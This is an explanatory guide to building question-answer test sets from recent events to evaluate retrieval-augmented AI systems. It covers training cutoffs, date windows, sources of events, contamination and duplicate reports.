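# Building question-answer test sets from recent events to evaluate retrieval-augmented AI systems

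## What these test sets measure and why they use recent events

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that searches for documents, or receives them from other software, before it answers a question. Training a language model on an enormous amount of text produces a fixed set of numbers, called its weights. The many facts a model can state from its weights alone, such as the capital of Peru or the winner of an old election, are its parametric knowledge. Retrieval supplies information the model lacks, especially news.

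Researchers test how well retrieval works by asking retrieval-augmented systems about events that happened after the model's training data ended. The model should not have learned the answers in training, so a correct answer most likely came from retrieval. Most of the work in building a test set is making sure its questions can't be answered from the training data.

The simplest systems work in two steps, which Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) describe in *RealTime QA*. A retriever picks a few documents from a large collection, and a language model then produces an answer from the question and those documents. One retriever in the paper, dense passage retrieval (DPR), turned the question and each 100-word passage of Wikipedia into a list of 768 numbers, scored each passage by how well its list matched the question's, and returned the best five. Another took five news articles from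 a Google search. When the language model was GPT-3, the software put the date, title and first two paragraphs of each article before the question.

Most newer systems are search agents, which run several searches in a row and use the results of each to choose the next. The agent that Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) built for *LiveNewsBench* can query a search engine, read some of the resulting pages in full, or stop and answer. Each query returns ten results with a short extract from each. The standard test allows five queries and five page visits per question.

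Developers usually announce a model's declared cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic warns in its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack accurate information about anything later than their cutoffs. Models already lack recent information when they are released. For example, the specifications of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* list a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, more than four months later. A model also has an effective cutoff, the date after which its measured knowledge of events drops sharply. This may differ from the declared cutoff, and a model may have more than one. A post-cutoff question is one whose answer nobody could have known until after the tested model's cutoff.

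### Why an old question does not settle the matter

When asked which country hosted the 2010 football World Cup, a system will answer South Africa. It may have found the answer on a web page or learned it during training. The score is the same either way, so a test made of such questions measures retrieval and recall together, in unknown proportions.

A query in the system's log proves only that a search took place. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran four models on a version of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions from 2025, and traced where the key information in each query had first appeared. For every model, more than half the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than anything it had retrieved. The agents were largely checking guesses, often good ones, since models of early 2026 could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions with search switched off,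 counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

The answer to a test question has to depend on a new event, because a model can sometimes answer a question about the present correctly from outdated information. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the most recent Emmy award for best drama series. *Succession* held the award when the paper was written, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could name it without knowing about the later win.

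### One question under three conditions

Suppose that on 14 October 2026 the imaginary port town of Halvern hires a firm called Osterlund Marine to rebuild its storm-damaged pier, and the local newspaper reports it. A test builder writes the question "Which firm won the contract in October 2026 to rebuild Halvern's storm-damaged pier?" and stores "Osterlund Marine" as the reference answer, which a grader will compare with the system's response. The model under test has a cutoff of 30 April 2026. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask a model every question in three ways, and the pier question can be asked in all three.

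In the closed-book condition, the model sees only the question and should fail to answer it. If it still answers "Osterlund Marine", then either its training data included text from after the declared cutoff or the answer was easy to guess, say because Osterlund built the original pier and has no serious rival on that coast. In either case, the question can't be used to measure how well this model searches. Accuracy over all the questions in this condition is the closed-book score, the baseline that retrieval has to improve on. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the baseline starts at 25%, the expected score from blind guessing.

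In the oracle condition, the test builder pastes the newspaper report in front of the question, so the model doesn't have to search and only has to pick out the firm's name. The oracle score is also a check on the test itself, because a wrong answer points to either poor reading or a bad question. For example, the report may name two firms, one for the design and one for the building work.

With retrieval switched on, the system gets only the question again and has to find the report itself, either on the live web or in a frozen corpus, a stored and dated collection of documents that stays the same for every system tested. If it failed closed-book but now answers correctly, the documents made the difference, unless it made a lucky guess. If it fails here but passed when given the report, it either didn't find the report or couldn't tell it apart from other results, such as an article about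 an earlier repair by another company.

The OKBench results show how testing under different conditions separates memory, reading and retrieval. They come from 2,350 multiple-choice questions that the software produced on 22 March 2025, and from models long since superseded. In the closed-book condition, where models answer without any articles, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 31.1% and the largest scored 54.0%. These scores were raised partly by questions about stories that had been in the news for months. When given the source article, most models above roughly three or four billion weights scored 90 to 95%, while those with a billion or fewer scored only 55 to 60% because they failed to read it correctly. Li and colleagues then gave one mid-sized model, Llama 3.1 8B, the top article that each of several retrievers found in the day's news. The model scored 90.5% with BM25,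 a retriever that ranks articles by the words they share with the question, and 66.3% with another retriever, DPR. The model and questions were the same, so the 24-point difference came from the retrievers.

On old questions, subtracting the closed-book score from the score with retrieval can badly misstate what search contributes, because search can make models lose correct answers as well as gain them. *LiveBrowseComp* describes an experiment in which the search tool still worked but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer from the frozen corpus. Six models that averaged 26.1% closed-book fell to 6.2%, because fruitless searching drew them away from answers they could give unaided. Post-cutoff questions nearly eliminate this problem, since the models don't already know the answers.

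All of this assumes that the system gets the answer by the route the test is designed to measure. Getting it any other way is contamination. This can happen when the system was trained on text from after its declared cutoff, or when it finds the test's own questions or answers on the web during the test, which is called search-time contamination. For example, an agent researching the Halvern pier question might open a page that lists the question with its answer, "Osterlund Marine", and the grader would record a successful search.

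### Fresh, verifiable and numerous

The builder of a test set wants events so recent that no tested model learned about them in training, answers that someone can confirm, and enough questions to distinguish a real difference between two scores from chance. These goals conflict, and the existing sets differ mainly in which one their builders compromised on.

For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agents to gather facts from 2026, but found too few, compared with older facts, to build complicated questions from new material alone. They allowed older facts in the body of each question and required only the final answer to rest on a new one. They plan to update the set once a year, citing the scarcity of new facts and the computing time needed to generate the set, about 40,000 GPU hours.

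New facts are also less certain. Early reports can contain rumours, and some figures are still changing. LiveBrowseComp excludes events with unsettled figures, such as a film's running box-office total. EvoBrowseComp has an agent cross-check each new fact on the web before using it. Even so, people who checked 400 of the finished questions found that 5.8% of the lists of supporting facts were not entirely correct.

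People can catch such errors, but slowly. For LiveBrowseComp, which has 335 questions, three reviewers assessed each question separately and a fourth cross-checked their results. For LiveNewsBench, one author read questions that had passed every automatic check, rejected about 15%, and stopped at 200 good ones. OKBench used no human reviewers to write or screen its 2,350 questions, which cost $4.21 in total. Li and colleagues accept some noise in return; reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear. This trade-off is reasonable for comparing retrievers that score 24 points apart, but not for distinguishing two agents that score two points apart.

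### From StreamingQA to the live sets

*StreamingQA* (2022), by Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, is the earliest of these sets. It draws on about 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and gives each question a date on which someone might have asked it. The researchers trained their own language model on the articles up to the end of 2019, so questions about the events of 2020 fall after the model's cutoff without the set needing new questions. The evaluation part has 27,620 questions generated by a language model and 8,758 written by people. The set suits researchers who train their own models, but it is no longer suitable for testing current commercial models because their training data includes news from 2020.

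RealTime QA posted about 30 new multiple-choice questions every Saturday from June 2022, taken from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today. Each round closed when the next appeared. Over the first year, GPT-3 scored 66.5% with Google's search results and 44.9% without retrieval. It scored 43.9% with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so retrieval from an outdated collection did not help. Kasai and colleagues checked the first six weeks of free-form answers by hand and found that 34% failed at retrieval and 13% at reading. Because the questions came from existing quizzes, the researchers could not control their content, and roughly one in ten needed no recent information. One such question was about the year in which Internet Explorer, retired that week, was first released.

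FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues published in 2023, has 600 fixed questions (500 for testing and 100 for development) whose answers its maintainers revise. Some answers almost never change, some change over several years, and some change within a year. A quarter of the questions rest on a false premise that the system has to point out. The writers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week so that they could keep up with the changes. On the FreshLLMs project page in October 2024, the maintainers said they updated the set weekly or on request. But because the questions are fixed, later models can learn the answers, and by late 2025 leading models were answering 55 to 74% of FreshQA without internet access.

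Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tried to filter such sets down to questions that require retrieval. They pooled recent questions from RealTime QA and FreshQA with thousands about obscure facts, then asked GPT-4 all of them closed-book. They dropped any question where GPT-4's answer shared even one word with the reference answer, which left 1,271 of the 9,336 questions.

The test sets from 2025 and 2026 have new questions in each edition, or dated release, and in most of them a language model writes the questions. OKBench can produce an edition on any day from the previous 24 hours of news. LiveNewsBench uses clusters of articles about one event to create multi-hop questions, which need facts from two or more documents. Quarterly updates are planned. LiveBrowseComp returns to human writers for harder questions, each of which depends on a fact that was less than 90 days old when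 the question was created. EvoBrowseComp aims for similar difficulty without human writers. In June 2026, the best model on its English half, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% with search.

RT-QA, which Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, pairs each question with a short program instead of a stored answer. The program visits a chosen website at test time and extracts the current answer. This allows questions about, for example, the average temperature in Beijing over the past three days. In a multi-hop version, the system must first identify the city that hosted a particular summit and then find the same figure for that city.

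The sizes below come from each test set's own paper, because later comparisons are not always reliable. For example, *LiveNewsBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists RealTime QA as having about ten questions per release, but that is the number from only one of RealTime QA's three quiz sites.

| Test set | Date | Source of events | Questions | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | Weekly from June 2022 | News quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today | About 30 a week | The sites' quiz writers |
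| FreshQA | October 2023, answers revised since | Writers' own choice of topics | 600, fixed | Researchers and freelancers |
| OKBench | Edition of 22 March 2025 | Previous 24 hours of news from 29 outlets | 2,350 | GPT-4.1 |
| LiveNewsBench | Events of November and December 2025 | Wikipedia's current events archive, with news articles | 340 in the test set, 200 of them checked by a person | GPT-5.1 |
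| RT-QA | April 2026 | Frequently updated websites in 12 fields | 320, in Chinese | A Claude 4.5 agent, with people checking and extending |
| LiveBrowseComp | May 2026 | Six public databases, including film, sport, earthquake and software-flaw records | 335 | Professional annotators |
| EvoBrowseComp | June 2026 | Live web search | 400 in English, 400 in Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.2 agents |

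## Finding when a model's knowledge ends and setting the date window

Whether a question is post-cutoff depends on which model answers it, so before collecting events, a builder needs a date after which none of the tested models could have learned an answer in training. The developers' declared cutoffs are easy to look up. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), a test in which AI agents redo the analyses of newly published biomedical studies, lists them for eight models of autumn 2026. The dates run from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model may know less or more than its declared cutoff suggests, and knowing more spoils the test.

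### Why the declared cutoff is only a starting point

A single declared cutoff date is a simplification, because each stage of training can add facts from a different period. Developers start with pretraining, the main stage, may continue with newer text, and finish with post-training, in which the model learns from example answers and from feedback on its own answers. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a set of dated questions about finance, cites two dates that Anthropic publishes for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's general and reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, but its full training data run to July 2025. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and January 2025 for some subject areas. A test builder who wants to rule out answers from memory needs the later date in each pair.

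The training text also varies in age. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a passage well. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. The researchers collected versions of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles for each month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they averaged each model's perplexity over the openings of that month's versions. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, since a model best predicts the version closest to the text it learned from.

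The lowest point fell in March 2020 for Pythia, whose training data contained a Wikipedia copy from that month, but in mid-2019 for RedPajama, whose data contained a March 2023 copy. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this older text had entered through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newer releases still contain many old pages. Deduplication software had also missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or footnote numbers.

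The Wikipedia result shows which period a model knows best, and for RedPajama that period was almost four years before its newest data. The method also requires the values of pᵢ for text the researcher chooses. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but the developers of closed models generally don't provide them.

Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the cutoffs that 35 models gave with the dates their developers declared. Grok-4 gave late 2023, about a year before the November 2024 date that its developer, xAI, declares. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024.

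### Detecting the drop with dated questions

Pęzik and colleagues find the cutoff by asking a model about events with known dates and looking for the point where its answers go wrong. This works on any model that can answer questions. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by story. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote 8,415 candidate questions from the articles. The researchers read them all and kept 1,713. Many of the rejected questions asked for something a model could have known before the article appeared, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The researchers kept questions about unpredictable facts, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

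Each model answers all 1,713 questions, about seven for each week of news, without search. The researchers prompt it to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how closely it matches the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). The researchers sort the scores by event date and run changepoint detection, which divides a series into stretches with different averages.

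Suppose eight questions, in date order, score 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 6. Cutting the series after the fourth score gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and reduces the sum of squared distances to 1.5. Extra cuts can always reduce this sum, so the method adds a penalty for each. With a penalty of 2, one cut gives a total of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, which is lower than the 6 for no cut. The best arrangement with two cuts gives 1.25 + 4 = 5.25. The method therefore chooses one cut and places the estimated cutoff between the fourth and fifth events. Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT, which finds the set of cuts with the lowest total without trying every combination and doesn't need to know the number of cuts in advance.

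Grok-4 gave the clearest result. It averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on events from the start of 2021 to late 2024. PELT found two drops, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and the share of questions the model refused to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. Grok-4's declared cutoff of November 2024 was about right.

Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its declared cutoff. Only the last drop matters for setting the date window. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer text. One reason to doubt this is that 12 of the 35 models in their study, from nine developers, had their first drop in February 2023. The questions may have become harder from that point, or the developers may have used similar web data.

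For gpt-oss-120b, PELT found a single drop, from 0.72 to 0.19, in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues compare this with a declared cutoff of July 2024, a month later than the date in the model card. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page gives 1 June 2024, about nine months after the drop. The model knows much less about events after the drop, but some of them are still in its training data. A builder who trusted the measured date and started the window in October 2023 would include about eight months of news on which OpenAI had trained the model.

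The method also works poorly on weak models. Google declares the same August 2024 cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the last drop came in May 2024 for the larger and January 2024 for the smaller, which scored only 0.36 even before that drop. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored so low throughout that PELT found no drop.

### Refusals can hide knowledge

A model can score lower on recent events even when it has the knowledge, because post-training can teach it to decline questions about events after a certain date that its pretraining data covered. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's score last dropped in June 2024, and it refused 99% of the questions about events after that. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as July 2024. It may lack the later facts, or it may have learned them but been trained to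 decline questions past July 2024. The same model might answer from memory in a retrieval test, which uses different instructions.

In FinCutBench's main test, Li and colleagues require the model to choose one of four answers so that it cannot refuse. The set has 9,000 questions about Chinese and US finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each model answers every question three times without search. They then fit the monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily and ends flat at a low level. They treat the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. To see how much the boundary depends on the choice of questions, they repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples.

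The table sets these boundaries beside the declared cutoffs that BioStudyBench and FinCutBench list.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Boundary in FinCutBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
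| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | June 2026 (version of 17 October) |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | March 2026 |

Several models' knowledge extends past their declared cutoffs. The boundary is the month when accuracy reaches its low level, so a boundary one month after the cutoff would be unsurprising. The gap is six months for Qwen3.8 27B and four for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol's boundary fell as early as March in some resamples. The boundary also varies by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its low level in June 2026 overall, but not until August for questions on economic policy and public affairs. All of these questions are financial, so the boundaries for sport or local news could differ. The low level can also be above chance, and a model may still recall individual facts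 from after the boundary.

### Opening the window

The window should open a margin after the latest cutoff among the tested models. For each model, the builder uses the latest cutoff the developer declares, or the measured cutoff if that is later. An early drop in measured knowledge, like that of gpt-oss-120b, does not justify opening the window sooner.

BioStudyBench used studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, leaving no margin after Claude Opus 5.5's June cutoff. Models with earlier cutoffs had a margin of two months for GPT-6 Astra and nine for Qwen3.8 27B. Li and colleagues acknowledge that published cutoffs can't prove that a model never saw a study in training.

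The gaps in the table suggest a margin of about two months after a measured cutoff, and four to six months where only a declared date exists. These figures are a judgement based on a handful of models, all tested on finance. Using only events from after the latest release date is safer, if the builder can wait. Downloadable weights can't contain anything later than their release. The release date is a weaker guarantee for a model behind an online service, because the developer can update the model after that date.

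Each candidate question also needs a date, which should be the day its answer first became public. This is often earlier than the date of the article the question came from. Suppose Halvern's council had posted its choice of Osterlund Marine online on 20 June, before the newspaper reported the contract on 14 October. A window that opens on 1 July would have to exclude the question, because the council's page could be in the training data of a model with a June cutoff.

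In biomedicine, the same problem arises when researchers post a preprint months before a journal publishes the paper. In BioStudyBench, Li and colleagues dated each study by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, which eliminated 95 candidates. They also found that databases sometimes enter 1 January when the month and day are missing, so a study from September could pass a search filter meant to exclude everything after June.

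The answer to a question can become public long after the event. LLMLagBench accepted a question about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census, because the answer was news in January 2022. It rejected one from February 2022 about Volodymyr Zelensky voicing Paddington Bear, because that was already public knowledge. FinCutBench dates economic statistics by their release, so September figures published in October belong to October. It cautions that some facts may have circulated earlier through professional channels it couldn't trace.

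### What each choice of window costs

Suppose a builder wants to test Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The builder has 800 candidate questions, 100 for each month from April to November 2026, and has dated each one by when its answer first became public.

| Basis for the window | Opens | Questions kept | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of Gemini 3.8 Flash (March) | 1 April | 800 | 0 |
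| Cutoff of GPT-6 Astra (30 April) | 1 May | 700 | 100 |
| Cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5 (June), the latest | 1 July | 500 | 300 |
| Latest cutoff plus two months | 1 September | 300 | 500 |
| Latest cutoff plus four months | 1 November | 100 | 700 |

Opening the window on 1 May would suit Gemini and GPT-6 Astra, but it would admit 200 questions from May and June that Claude Opus 5.5 may have learned about in training. If Opus 5.5 could answer half of them from memory, it would get 100 of the 700 questions (14%) right without searching. Opening the window in September removes those questions and allows for knowledge that runs slightly past the declared cutoff. FinCutBench has no measured boundary for Opus 5.5, but the result for Haiku 5.5, which has the same declared cutoff, supports a margin of about two months. Opening in November would be safer but would leave only 100 questions.

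The builder could also give each model its own window and keep 800, 700 and 500 questions. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting test, did this with a pool of 120 questions, most of them about events in late 2025 and early 2026. For each model, it removed questions that had opened before the model's cutoff, since news bearing on the outcome might already have been in the training data. GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) lost 2 questions, the two Gemini 3 models (January 2025) lost 12 each, the two DeepSeek V4 models (May 2025) lost 52 each, and GPT-5.4 (August 2025) lost 65.

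The removed questions had greatly inflated GPT-5.4's score without search. It scored 69.2% on all 120 questions, the highest of the seven models compared, but 52.7% on the 55 that remained. GPT-4o, which lost almost nothing, stayed at 53%.

Separate windows preserve more questions, but the models then answer different sets, so a difference between two models' scores may come from the questions rather than the models. A common window is better for ranking systems, and it would have left the same 55 questions for every model with a declared cutoff. Separate windows make sense for comparing one model with and without search, because both scores then come from the same questions.

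### Why telling a model to forget does not work

Test builders could keep older questions if each model could be instructed to answer as if it had learned nothing after a chosen date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) introduced three sets of questions to test such prompted cutoffs. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same sets to test GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. An answer counted as a success if it fitted what was known before the pretended cutoff.

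With a plain instruction, the models succeeded on 65 to 81% of questions that asked directly about a later event. They did worse on indirect questions, where the later event affected the answer only through its consequences. Llama succeeded on 39% of these, GPT-4o on 51% and gpt-oss-120b on 62%. Success rates rose when the prompt had the model first restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, but even the best prompt for each model failed on 29 to 41% of the indirect questions. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step reduced its success rate from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. If so, the problem may be worse for newer models that reason at length before answering.

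The wording and position of the instruction also affect how much later knowledge leaks into answers. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found less leakage with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than with "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. More capable models did not leak less, because they had memorised more of what they were supposed to ignore. The researchers then trained two small Qwen2.5 models to judge whether an answer respected a cutoff, which cut leakage by 42 and 38 percentage points. But a test builder can't retrain someone else's commercial model, and retraining would change the system under test. BioStudyBench uses studies that appeared after the models' actual cutoffs, citing earlier failures of prompted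 cutoffs.

In a retrieval test, the instruction also conflicts with the task. The system would have to answer "Osterlund Marine" if it found the newspaper report, but withhold the name if it came only from its training data. The grader couldn't tell whether the system had followed the instruction.

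## Choosing sources and collecting recent events

After setting the date window, the builder needs events that fall inside it and articles or records that document them. The builder can only write questions about events that the chosen sources cover. For example, a builder who collects only national news would probably never learn about Halvern's pier.

### News feeds

Many news sites publish an RSS feed, a list of their latest articles in a form that software can read. For OKBench, Li and colleagues use the feeds of 29 outlets, including the BBC, Reuters and Al Jazeera. On each run, their software collects articles from the past 24 hours and saves their titles, authors, publication dates, text and web addresses.

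This method is quick and inexpensive, and nobody has to decide which events matter. But the software uses only the first day's coverage, so it can turn an early mistake into a reference answer before the outlet corrects it. Feeds also contain many articles that don't report events. Seven of the 29 outlets are technology sites such as PC Gamer, and two are the lifestyle magazines GQ and Vanity Fair.

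Real news reports contain old facts too. One OKBench question from February 2025 asked in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. The pope was in hospital that month, but the operation took place in 1957. Reviewers rejected a similar question about the birth date of George Foreman, a boxer who had just died. In the finished set, these mistakes show up as questions that models answer correctly with search switched off.

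### Lists of events

Zhang and colleagues start LiveNewsBench from events rather than articles. They take the events from Wikipedia's Current Events page, where editors log major world events each day with a short summary of each. GPT-4.1 rewrites each summary as a search query, and a search engine looks for articles from about 100 allowed outlets, published from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it. The software adds any news articles that the Wikipedia page cites, and GPT-4.1 discards any that are about something else. This leaves an average of 5.3 articles per event.

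A group of articles supplies material for multi-hop questions and can include later reports that correct earlier ones. The drawbacks are a wait of up to 11 days and a higher cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a release of about 1,100 questions costs $700, far more than an OKBench edition.

An article published before the event may already give the answer, for example by naming a new minister the day before the swearing-in. The builder should therefore date each question by the earliest article in the group that contains the answer.

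The list also includes only events that Wikipedia's editors consider important. A contract to repair a small town's pier would not appear.

### Structured databases

*LiveBrowseComp* draws on six sources that add a date to every record: TMDB for films and television, RAWG for video games, SportsDB for sports matches, the US Geological Survey (USGS) for earthquakes, the CVE and NVD databases for software flaws, and GDELT for news from around the world.

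The software applies the 90-day limit and removes events that are unsettled or too famous. GDELT needs the most cleaning. The filters reduce its 459,000 articles to about 1,000, partly by removing paywall notices, error pages and texts under 150 characters. A human writer receives one of the remaining records, such as one for an eight-minute documentary released in Britain on 2 March 2026, and researches a question based on it.

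Databases make it easy to select facts by date, and their fixed fields are harder to misread than a news article. But the date may be for the release or the record rather than the day the fact became public. A film's cast, for example, may be known months before the film comes out. LiveBrowseComp acknowledges that some of its facts may have leaked or been public before the 90-day window.

The databases also limit the range of subjects. Five of the six cover one field each, so court rulings, elections and council contracts can come only from GDELT.

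### Recorded changes in Wikidata

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *AntiLeakBench* that newly published text may not contain new knowledge. For example, new exam questions or programming problems may overlap with material already in a model's training data. OKBench's question about the pope's lung has the same problem. Wu and colleagues therefore look for facts that have changed rather than new documents.

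They find these changes in Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami", often with start and end dates. For each subject and relation, the software sorts the facts by start date. If a new object appears after the model's cutoff and differs from the old one, the software treats it as new knowledge. Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami would count for a model whose cutoff came before it. A player who left a club and later returned would not count, because the old answer would be right again.

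The software then searches the edit history of the relevant Wikipedia page for a version saved after the change. It accepts the version if the summary mentions both the subject and the object. When Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of single-hop questions, 97.3% of the supporting pages and 96.7% of the answers were correct.

A recorded change also provides the outdated answer, which helps to show when a model is relying on memory. AntiLeakBench includes the outdated answer as one of four choices and gives the model the updated Wikipedia page. In the 2024 experiments, one model, Mistral-Nemo, sometimes relied on memory despite having the page, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3% as the changes became more recent.

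Wu and colleagues overstate their case when they call their questions "strictly contamination-free". Wikidata's start date is when a change took effect, but clubs and governments often announce moves and appointments weeks earlier, so a model's training data could already contain the answer. The method also misses most events, such as earthquakes and court rulings, because they don't usually replace one object with another in Wikidata.

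### Open web search by an agent

For EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues let software agents search the whole web. The researchers divided nine broad subjects, such as science and the economy, into 50 narrower ones. For each, DeepSeek-V3.2 looked for people, organisations, products, places and events that were new in 2026 or had changed significantly that year. Its instructions called for official websites and established news outlets, not blogs. This produced about 50,000 seed entities, the starting points for questions.

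An agent starts from each seed and collects facts by running more searches and following links, using only pages it has opened. It labels a fact as new if it became public on or after 1 January 2026. Another agent cross-checks the new facts and discards old facts it considers too well known. If fewer than five facts remain, the search continues. In total, the agents made about 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits, or roughly 70 searches and 80 visits for each of the 800 finished questions.

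This method can reach material that no feed or database covers, including Halvern's council website. It also combines sources well, with an average question drawing on 4.2 websites. But nobody can tell which events the agents overlooked, and a second run could produce a very different selection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may reflect DeepSeek-V3.2's biases. The model may also label an old fact as new because it found it in a recent article. As with OKBench, a question about such a fact would show up as one that models can answer without searching.

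### Prominent or obscure events

Prominent events have many independent reports, so their facts are easier to confirm, but models can often guess the answers to questions about them. One LiveNewsBench question asked which US agency attacked a Venezuelan dock in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and several other leading models correctly answered "the CIA" without searching, because the agency has a long history of covert operations abroad.

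Information about prominent events may also enter newer models sooner. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests this can happen within days, as developers update their models after pretraining, but it doesn't measure the delay. Its filters score each event and keep those that reach a minimum.

| Source | What earns points | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT | A language model's ratings of the audience, the fame of those involved and the effect on society | Average of 2.0 to 4.0 |
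| TMDB | Low popularity, few votes, no box-office revenue, a language other than English | At least 2.5 |
| RAWG | Few ratings, few users adding the game, no score on the review site Metacritic | At least 2.5 |
| CVE/NVD | High severity, a known exploit, a single affected product, recent disclosure | At least 2.0 |
| SportsDB | Finals and championships, attendance above 50,000, any sport other than football | At least 1.5 |
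| USGS | High magnitude, unusual depth, tsunami alerts, reports of shaking | At least 1.5 |

The film and game filters select obscure items, but the software, sports and earthquake filters partly favor prominent ones, since they give more points to severe flaws, well-attended matches and strong earthquakes. The sports filter is also easy to pass, because any event outside football automatically earns 1.5 points. The set may therefore include more prominent events than its description suggests.

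Even so, every model tested on LiveBrowseComp in spring 2026 scored below 2% without search, while models from late 2025 scored between 3.5% and 21.5% on LiveNewsBench. Obscurity probably explains only part of the difference, because LiveBrowseComp's questions are also more complicated. EvoBrowseComp's questions are similarly complicated but don't exclude famous new facts, and most models still scored below 5% on them without search.

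Obscure events are harder to check. The evidence for a question about the eight-minute documentary included its TMDB entry, a production company's website and an independent film page. All three could repeat the same mistake from a press release. The reference answer would then be wrong, so every system would be marked wrong and the question could easily be mistaken for a very difficult one. If the few pages about the event disappear, the question becomes impossible to answer.

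A sensible compromise is to choose events with two or three independent reports but no worldwide coverage. LiveBrowseComp's GDELT filter comes closest to this, because it removes global headlines and the lowest-scoring items, which are mostly spam.

### Copies of the same story

Reports from different outlets may not be independent, because news agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their stories to other outlets, which may change the headline or cut the ending. If the agency makes a mistake, every copy repeats it. Wang and colleagues say that over 90% of EvoBrowseComp's questions need at least three independent sources, but they count different websites as independent, even though these could all carry the same agency report.

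Copied articles can also make a test set look larger than it is. OKBench's software checks each question separately for clarity, so it could accept two versions of the same question from two copies of an article. One popular story would then have too much influence on the score. LiveNewsBench prevents much of this repetition by grouping articles by event, but its relevance check wouldn't remove copies, because they are about the right event.

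The builder can find copies by comparing runs of consecutive words. Suppose a 400-word agency report contains 396 different five-word runs, and a newspaper prints only the first 300 words, which contain 296 of them. The two versions share 75% of the runs, while two independently written reports would share very few. A newspaper that printed only the first 100 words would share 96 runs, or 24%. The builder should therefore also calculate what share of the shorter text's runs appear in the longer one, which is 100% for both shortened versions.

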